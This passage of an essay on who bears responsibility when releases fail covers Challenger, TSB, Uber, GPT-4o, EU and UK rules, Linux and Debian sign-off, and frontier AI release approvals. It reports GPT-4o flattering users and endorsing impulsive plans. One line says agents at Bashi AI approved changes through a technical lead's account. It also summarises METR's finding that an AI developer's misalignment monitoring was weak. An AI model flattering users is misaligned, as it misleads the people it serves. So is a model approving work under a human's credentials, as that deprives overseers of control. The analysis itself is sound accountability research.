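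Thiokol demoted McDonald, the manager who had refused to sign, after he told the commission about the objections. According to LAist, the company relented when a member of Congress introduced a resolution that threatened its NASA contracts. It then promoted McDonald and put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

### TSB's migration

On the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers, about 5.2 million people, from a computer system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to one built for it by its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did technology in the branches. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December 2018 to resolve. Returning to the Lloyds system after the move was practically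 impossible.

The board had the final say and delegated the last approval to a sub-committee. The sub-committee's main evidence was a 972-page memo in which each senior executive attested that their part of the bank was ready. The attestations were identical except for an extra paragraph from Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer. In it, he stated that SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that had built the new system and would run it, was prepared. SABIS had confirmed this to him, and he wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

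The confirmation was a letter that SABIS had sent on 5 April. In it, SABIS reported test results but said that some tests were still to come, and that it was confident they would reveal nothing worrying. It also passed on assurances from three of the four suppliers it considered critical, and predicted that the fourth would send one too. Most of these statements came with caveats about unfinished work. The letter was in an online store of evidence but not in the board's papers, so the directors depended on Abarca's paragraph.

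The regulator fined Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise SABIS, a duty that British law places on senior bank managers. Its criticisms amount to a list of questions that he should have asked:

- Had SABIS examined the suppliers' assurances critically, or only collected them?
- Had the outstanding tests now passed? They finished on 17 April, the date of his attestation, but he never requested an updated letter.
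- Could SABIS really run the whole system, given the faults in the payment, mobile and cash-machine services that had already moved?
- How well did SABIS test, monitor and control its suppliers' work?

Abarca could have asked all of these questions without reading any code. They are about where an assurance came from and whether it was still true, which is often all a senior approver can realistically check. Someone approving an AI model based on another team's evaluation could ask nearly the same questions.

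He also had the knowledge and standing to ask them. He ran the migration programme, and he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in 2015. He was instrumental in postponing the migration in September 2017, so he had real influence over the date. His position was therefore very different from that of an approver who has forty releases to sign by noon and sees only that the automated checks have passed.

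It is hard to say whether better questions from TSB's board would have prevented the failed migration. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB hired to review the migration, found that the system was "neither stable nor complete" when the board approved it, according to The Independent. FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review* reports that SABIS had recommended testing only one of the data centres, to avoid interrupting cash machines. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes one board member as saying that this decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board". Slaughter and May thought the board should have asked more common-sense questions, and a direct question about what SABIS had tested, and where, might well have uncovered the decision.

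Abarca was fined £81,620, a little over five weeks' pay. The regulator started with 15% of his annual income of about £777,000 and took off 30% because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB itself paid £29.75 million to one regulator and £18.9 million to another, according to the Bank of England, for a total almost 600 times his fine. The chief executive, Paul Pester, stepped down. The Independent put TSB's costs from the failure at £370 million, though another report gives £330 million.

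The organisation therefore paid most of the financial penalties, and a person with considerable control paid a much smaller one. This is close to what critics of the moral crumple zone want. The process took almost five years, however, and the regulator could trace responsibility to Abarca partly because TSB had written down in advance which risks and suppliers were his.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

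Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis to charge Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with the victim's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

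The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained what went wrong much more fully in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

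The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert during that second. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision, and by then it couldn't. It sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the impact.

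Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber designed its system to switch this off during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but a closed-course test by a British research organisation supported it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking on.

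The company had also weakened its human safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the videos. Even so, in under a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, which should have suggested that the problem went beyond one careless employee. The division had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

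The operator still bears some of the blame. She knew that phones were forbidden, and she had looked at hers 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. However, she had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and the investigators noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails.

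The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign blame, but the order of these findings is likely to influence readers, as the investigators' list of events did for Air France Flight 447. The NTSB's chairman was more even-handed in calling the actions of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", as quoted in Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*.

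The Uber case is the closest of these to a moral crumple zone, but the fit is imperfect because the operator could have braked. She could not restore Volvo's automatic braking, rewrite the software or bring back a second operator. Her failure was also far easier to prove than Uber's, because her phone records covered the whole trip, while Uber's decisions were made by many people over many months (the problem of many hands).

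Uber's reliance on the operator to step in may have done further harm by allowing the company's engineers to accept weak automatic braking. A software team relies on an approver in the same way if it leaves out a difficult test because the approver will look at the release anyway.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the decision in May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

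The update had passed its automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, so no score supported their impression. OpenAI released the update based on the good results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

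Like Boisjoly, the testers had noticed something real but couldn't quantify it, and the people who could stop the release treated the missing number as a reason to go ahead. But Thiokol's engineers predicted a catastrophe and explicitly opposed the launch, while "slightly off" is a much milder warning that doesn't necessarily mean a release should stop.

OpenAI said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to add evaluations for sycophancy and to let some users try updates early and give feedback.

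The promise to act on testers' judgement is the most important of these changes, because it shifts part of the burden of proof back to those who want to launch. But testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many releases that would turn out fine, and OpenAI did not publish how often this happens. If the company blocks every such release, it will have the same problem as the strict approver who stopped far more good releases than bad ones.

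OpenAI took the blame as a company and didn't publicly name the person who made the final decision. That spared any individual from becoming a scapegoat, but it means outsiders can't tell whether that person heard the testers' concerns directly or read a one-line summary. The account is also OpenAI's own, and there has been no public inquiry like the ones into Challenger and the Uber crash. Still, few companies admit in such detail that their own testers had doubts.

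Sycophantic answers may have harmed some people in those few days, but OpenAI could withdraw the update and restore the earlier version, whereas TSB had nothing to return to. An approver needs stronger evidence before signing a release that nobody can undo.

### Amazon's reported rule

In March 2026, news reports described a leaked internal Amazon note that would have required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted software changes. Amazon denied introducing such a rule. The public evidence doesn't settle what the note's writers intended, so this case can't show how a sign-off rule works in practice or whether one prevents failures.

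Under a rule like the one in the reports, a senior engineer would generally have the skill to judge a change and the standing to refuse it, which is a better position than many approvers are in. The difficulty is the number of changes they would have to review. If most engineers at a company use AI tools, "AI-assisted" describes most of its changes, and a small group of senior people would have to approve nearly all of them.

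The rule would also make the senior engineer who reviewed a change an obvious person to question after a failure, alongside the engineer who made it. Whether the senior engineer ended up in a moral crumple zone would depend on whether the company reduced their other work to make time for reviews. A sensible rule would probably select changes by how much damage they could do rather than by whether AI helped write them.

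### Microsoft's November 2026 outage

In November 2026, Microsoft 365 had an outage caused by a fault that had reportedly shipped months earlier. Microsoft said AI did not cause the outage, according to the Associated Press. The delay raises the question of what an approver could have seen on the day of the release.

If the fault had no effect at first, the tests would have passed and the canary stage would have revealed nothing, since it catches only faults that appear while engineers are watching. Suppose a program fails once a list grows beyond a million entries, and the list has 600,000 on release day and gains 100,000 a month. The program would fail four months later, so an approver who watched the release for a week would see no sign of the fault.

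That doesn't automatically excuse the approver. A good reviewer might have noticed the limit in the code, or asked what would happen as the list grew. If the test report contained a warning about large lists and the approver ignored it, the long delay doesn't reduce their blame. If there was no warning and the limit was buried in thousands of changed lines, blaming the approver would be a clear example of the moral crumple zone. We can't tell which of these happened at Microsoft from the date the fault shipped.

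Delay also makes it harder to say which approval mattered. A dormant fault often needs a later change to trigger it, and a different person may have approved that change. Each approver could truthfully say that the release they signed worked when they signed it. By the time the fault appears, the original approver may have changed jobs, and the company may have built so much on top of the faulty version that it can't simply roll that version back.

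For faults like this, an approver's most useful questions are probably about recovery, since answering them doesn't require predicting the particular fault. The approver could ask how quickly the company would notice a failure four months from now, and whether it could switch off the new feature without removing everything added since.

### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out Amazon because the rule's existence is disputed, and Microsoft because the reports contain too little detail about the approval.

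| Case | Who approved | What they knew | Power to stop it | Who bore the consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger | Kilminster signed for Thiokol, and NASA's senior officials launched | Kilminster knew of the engineers' objections, but the senior officials didn't | Considerable for both | The crew died, the commission criticised both organisations, and Thiokol demoted McDonald |
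| TSB | The board, relying on its executives | Abarca knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote | Considerable, as the earlier postponement shows | Customers lost access, and regulators fined the bank heavily and Abarca lightly |
| Uber | The company chose the software and staffing, and the operator supervised the car | The company knew that operators used phones, and the operator knew the rule | The operator could brake but not change the design | A pedestrian died, a court convicted the operator, and Uber faced no criminal charge |
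| GPT-4o | OpenAI, without publicly naming an individual | Good scores and some testers' doubts | Full, and the company could also undo the release | Users got a worse model, and OpenAI publicly took the blame |

Kilminster and Abarca both had real control, so neither fits the moral crumple zone. Organisations took most of the blame for Challenger and GPT-4o, and most of the penalties for TSB's failure. The Uber operator is the only person in these cases who took most of the legal blame for a failure that others had made much more likely.

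More commonly in these cases, the approval process gave too little weight to somebody's doubts. Thiokol's engineers, OpenAI's testers and the suppliers who added caveats to their assurances had all indicated that some questions were unsettled. By the time the approval was complete, only a signed fax, a good set of scores or a single confident paragraph remained. It might have helped to attach the objections to the approval, in the objectors' own words, so that the last person to sign had to read them. Another signature would not have helped much. NASA changed its process after Challenger so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. But when the shuttle Columbia broke up 17 years later, investigators again found that organisational barriers had blocked safety concerns.

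Moral crumple zones may be more common than this small group of cases suggests. Disasters that lead to public inquiries tend to involve large decisions, which senior people approve. When a junior approver takes the blame for a faulty price calculation, the only record is usually an internal incident report. Published cases are therefore least likely to include junior approvers, who are the people most likely to be in a moral crumple zone.

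### What failures leave out

Cases chosen because they failed can't show how often sign-off prevents harm. In the earlier example of a thousand releases, the approver signed 14 of the 20 defective ones, while an approver who caught 90% would have signed only two. Either way, every defective release that reaches users has a signature on it. Somebody who studied only those failures would conclude that approval doesn't work, even if the approver had stopped 18 of the 20 defective releases.

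The same inquiries also mention times when the approval process did stop a release. NASA called off Challenger's launch the day before the accident because of high winds. TSB postponed its migration in 2017 when the system clearly wasn't ready. Nobody held a public inquiry into what those decisions prevented, and it would be difficult to find out because neither the launch nor the migration took place on its original date.

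Mistaken refusals are also missing from these case reports. People remember McDonald because he was right. An engineer who blocked a launch over a nonexistent fault would have cost NASA money and been forgotten, so stories like McDonald's may make warnings look more reliable than they are. Hindsight adds to this effect, because everyone who reads the SABIS letter now knows that the migration failed, while the directors had a 972-page memo and no way of knowing which page would matter.

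On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. One had been cold and another warm, so temperature didn't seem to explain the damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later added the flights without damage, and the link to cold became obvious. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether its approvers are useful would have to examine the releases that went well and the ones they refused, as well as the ones that failed.

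## What laws and written policies ask of the person who signs

Carlos Abarca had to answer for TSB's failed migration because British rules had given him specific duties in writing. Most approvers work under much vaguer rules. A rule shows whom its writers meant to hold responsible, and whether that person is also supposed to get the means to do the job. Because it is evidence only of what its writers wanted, it can't show whether approvers catch more defects.

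### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act divides human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

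The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the EU AI Act mentions by name. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants, the developer must supply a way to overrule the score, and the bank must make sure that the loan officer is allowed to use it.

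When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other features, two competent people must separately verify each match before the deployer acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement. Separate verification matters because nurses in the hospital study did only 1% of their required double checks independently.

These are all duties of companies and public bodies. Neither article places any duty on the employee who does the overseeing, who appears only as somebody the organisation must equip. On paper, this is close to what Elish wanted. In practice, the privacy association IAPP says, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight properly. The chart doesn't show whether the employee doing the overseeing can stop anything.

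These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A bank that assigns oversight to an untrained loan officer today is therefore not breaching Article 26, and no court has had to decide what "necessary support" means.

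### Watching a system and approving its release

Article 14 is about a system in use, while a release approver decides whether anyone should use it. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer's overseer sees one ranking at a time and can overrule it. The approver decides, before a new version has ranked anyone, whether it should rank every customer's applicants, so the approver's mistake could affect far more people.

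Yet the Act requires less for the person who signs before release. Under Article 47, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex V requires the declaration to include the signer's name, function and signature, but doesn't require the signer to have any particular competence or the authority to hold the system back. By issuing the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance, so the legal duty stays with the company. That protects the signer from the regulator, but managers can still blame them.

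Gaube and colleagues define oversight more broadly, to include correcting single outputs in real time, watching for patterns that call for retraining or redesign, and enforcing regulations and contracts. A release approver could be good at watching for patterns, but would need data on how earlier versions performed for users, which many approval screens leave out.

AI agents make the line between release and use harder to draw. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she had to approve every reply, she might as well write them herself. They propose that she set the agent's limits in advance, including when it must ask her, then inspect its logs and revise the limits. They argue that this could satisfy Article 14. If they are right, a decision made before the system acts can count as oversight, but only when the same person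 sets the limits and later checks what happened, and a typical release approver does neither.

### The case against oversight duties

Green (2022) reviewed the evidence on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly can't do what oversight policies expect of them. They follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Explanations don't reliably help and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

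Green's more original objection is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. But the chief had admitted the system was wrong about 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it anyway. Having people check the matches gave the leaders a reason to adopt the system and later let them blame someone else for the error.

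Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. There is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court's original worries about errors and bias remain. A company gives similarly unhelpful advice when it tells an approver to use the pipeline's results but not to depend on them.

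As an alternative, Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in a written report before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public would then help decide whether to approve it. A software company could apply the first step by measuring how many planted defects its approvers catch before it counts their sign-off as a safeguard.

There are some good replies to Green. Michigan once used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have been different, and 44% is still terrible, but the reviewers seem to have spared many innocent people. Green acknowledges that some kinds of oversight might improve. In some experiments,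 people did better when they made an initial decision before seeing the algorithm's advice, much as Tetlock's participants thought more carefully when they hadn't yet taken a position.

Most of Green's evidence also comes from people judging individual predictions, which is often the task an algorithm does best. A release approver can ask for another test or a smaller rollout, and neither requires predicting better than the algorithm. Green adds that some systems are unjust however accurate they are, and that even perfect oversight would legitimise them. That argument is persuasive for some police surveillance but has little bearing on an online shop's discount calculator.

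### What the person is there for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers who require a human rarely explain what that person should do. They list nine possible roles. The person might correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. The person might also be there to prove that something has been done, to slow the process down, to preserve a job, or to connect the system with its users.

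An approver's role determines what counts as success. Approvers who are there to correct errors have failed if they never find any, while those who are there to slow releases down have succeeded if each release takes a day longer, even if they spend that day on something else. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in automated systems are mainly there as proof that somebody did something. A company could find out whether this is true of its approvers by asking managers what the sign-off is for and comparing their answers.

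They accept that a person can fairly be responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. One of their cases shows how somebody can have formal power but lack the information. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain had switched it to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, though he later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. It then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

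### Can a law make people aware of a bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They think it places the duty awkwardly, because the provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload and training. A provider could also try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that the deployer's duty to provide training and support should cover automation bias too.

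In Skitka's flight simulations, awareness of automation bias helped prevent some errors but not others, so a law that required fewer errors would be more useful than one that required awareness. But it would be harder to write, because researchers disagree about what reduces the bias. A heavy-handed warning could lead overseers to reject good automated advice.

A breach would also be hard to prove. An overseer who approved one bad output might have relied on the machine, or might have checked carefully and reached the same wrong conclusion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look at time stamps for signs of inattention. That would catch somebody who approved forty releases in a minute, but not people like the circuit-board inspectors, who spent as long as usual and still overlooked more.

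It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Suppose a provider considers its hiring system fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may be biased towards the machine, or may recognize that a difference of one person in such a small group is weak evidence of unfairness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly finds that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective.

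Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research, so that companies have to keep up with it. This is sensible, although "the current state of research" gives an engineer little idea of what to build. They suggest the standards could instead contain a checklist verified by psychologists, which would be easier to follow but would go out of date.

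An EU court ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, suggests that a person's signature may not be enough to turn an automated decision into a human one. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people. The court held that a loan decision can fall under this restriction if the bank's employee relies decisively on the score, even if the employee has formal power to decide otherwise. The ruling doesn't apply to ordinary software releases, but the court's approach would suit them. It gave more weight to what had determined the outcome than to who was officially in charge.

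### Named managers and liable companies

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes individuals answer for what they control. It began for banks in 2016, after regulators struggled to hold executives responsible for the financial crisis because so many committees had shared the decisions. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they take up the post, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. At larger firms, one senior manager is responsible for operations and technology.

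If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first passed a version that required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but repealed it before it took effect. Managers may delegate work, provided they choose suitable people and supervise them.

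This standard would apply to the right person in many failed releases. A junior engineer who has to approve forty changes by noon is not usually a senior manager. The executive who set up that queue may well be one, and would have to explain why it was reasonable. But "reasonable steps" can turn into paperwork, as process accountability often does. TSB's executives had many written assurances, and a manager who expects an investigation has good reason to collect them.

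The EU's new Product Liability Directive places no liability on individual employees. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and requires the maker to compensate people harmed by a defect, even if nobody at the company was careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. If the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

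A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't use that defence if its own software update introduced the defect, so companies that release software continuously can become liable for products that were originally fine.

The directive imposes liability without fault only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the 3,000 customers overcharged by the discount release would have to rely on other laws. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

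The two regimes could both apply to the same company. The directive lets victims receive compensation without anyone having to identify the employee at fault, while the Senior Managers Regime gives an executive a personal reason to prevent the next failure. Neither stops a company from dismissing the engineer who approved the release.

### Signing off code in Linux and Debian

Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must carry a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives the contributor's name. By signing, the contributor certifies that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under an open-source licence, and accepts that the record will stay public. The signature does not guarantee the code's quality. The project introduced this rule in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. Maintainers who pass a change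 along add their own lines, so anyone can see whose hands it went through.

A separate line, "Reviewed-by", covers quality. Reviewers use it to state that they have carried out a technical review and believe the change is sound. Under the project's guidelines, they do not guarantee that the change will work in every situation. This sign-off is more honest than most because it records what the reviewer did and believed, without making them promise something they couldn't know. A company could put the same wording next to its "Approve" button.

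The Linux kernel's guidelines forbid AI tools from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify a right to submit code. The person who submits AI-generated code must review it, add their own line and take full responsibility for it. They can credit the tool in an "Assisted-by" line. At Bashi AI, agents approved changes through the technical lead's account. The kernel's rule prohibits the equivalent, which is an AI tool adding a person's Signed-off-by line, but nobody can tell from the line alone whether a person typed it.

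Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a complete operating system, voted on AI-assisted contributions in August 2026. According to the tallies in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), at least 409 of its 1,045 developers ranked eight proposals and the option of rejecting them all. A ban on AI-assisted contributions needed three votes in favour for every one against, but it received 144 in favour and 257 against. The winning proposal neither endorses nor forbids AI tools. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and remain accountable for its quality and legality. If they automate changes to many packages, a person should oversee the process and answer for the results.

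The runner-up, which lost by 203 votes to 148, would have gone further by requiring contributors to be ready to justify their changes, which is the core of accountability in Bovens's sense. It would also have told them to disclose substantial use of AI, which Debian now only encourages. As Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out, a reviewer therefore often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a change. Knowing might help the reviewer decide which kinds of mistakes to look for, though it wouldn't prove that the code was bad.

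Debian's rule is reasonable for a contributor who chooses what to submit and when. It is harder on reviewers, because it makes people responsible for careful review without giving the project more time for it. Smith (2026), in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*, quotes an industry analyst who supports the rule but warns that reviewers are already scarce.

### Who approves the most advanced AI models

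Approvers for the most advanced models are far more senior than those for ordinary software. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group reviews two reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They received similar reports, along with comments from inside and outside the company. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. In 2026 Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports, in which it argues that the overall risk from its models is acceptable.

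Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, applies when a model reaches a level of capability that could cause severe harm. A corporate governance body must then decide whether the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, is good enough for release. The framework doesn't name an individual who has to sign.

People at this level can refuse a release, order more tests and change the deadline, so they are not in a moral crumple zone. They also have a strong commercial interest in saying yes. Their main difficulty is probably judging the evidence, because they can't repeat the tests themselves and have to rely on their staff's reports.

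METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has examined some of these reports with access to material that Anthropic did not publish. In March 2026, its reviewers thought Anthropic's evidence about one model was generally clear but that more analysis would have helped in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

METR was much less reassuring in October 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods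 would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An executive with this evidence could honestly sign a statement that the risk is probably low, but not one that the company has ruled out misalignment. If the approval depends on the model not being capable enough, it should record that reason and expire when a more capable model arrives, because the reason may no longer hold.

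The withheld examples also matter for boards, because a director who reads only the public version of such a report might feel more confident than reviewers who have seen the rest.

### What the signer gets in return

It is fair to hold an approver accountable for a release only if they know the job is theirs and have information, time and the power to refuse. They also need some protection after an honest mistake, or they will have a reason to hide it. Laws and written policies differ greatly in how much of this they provide.

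| Rule | Name | Information | Time | Power to refuse | Protection after an honest mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, overseer of a system in use | Deployer assigns people | Provider must make the system understandable | No minimum | Can overrule or stop the system | The Act's duties fall on companies |
| AI Act, signer of the declaration | Required on the form | No rule about what the signer must see | No minimum | Not specified | Provider assumes legal responsibility |
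| Senior Managers Regime | Required, with regulator's approval | Manager has to seek it out | No minimum | Usually considerable | Regulator must prove a lack of reasonable steps |
| Product Liability Directive | Not needed | Courts can order companies to disclose evidence | Not covered | Not covered | Company pays, but can still discipline staff |
| Linux kernel | Required | The change and its history | No fixed deadline | Can decline to sign | Reviewers don't guarantee that the code works |
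| Debian | Contributor is accountable | The change, with AI use often undisclosed | Volunteers set their own pace | Can decline to upload | No specific rule |
| AI developers' policies | Executives or a committee | Reports on capabilities, risks and safeguards | No published minimum | Full | No specific rule for mistaken approvals |

The most obvious gap is that none of these rules guarantees the signer a minimum amount of time, although having only a few minutes per release can make the other provisions worthless. Regulators could fill part of this gap by interpreting the "necessary support" in Article 26 to include a manageable workload. Laux and Ruschemeier's argument suggests this interpretation, since workload is one of the causes of automation bias.

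The clearest standard for excusing a mistake protects senior managers in finance, even though they already have the most control over what goes wrong. A junior approver at a software company usually has no equivalent protection and depends on the leniency of the people who review the incident. A company could fix this without waiting for a new law by promising in its release policy not to punish an approver who took reasonable steps with the time and information available. The policy would have to state those steps, so the company would have to decide what it expects an approver to do.
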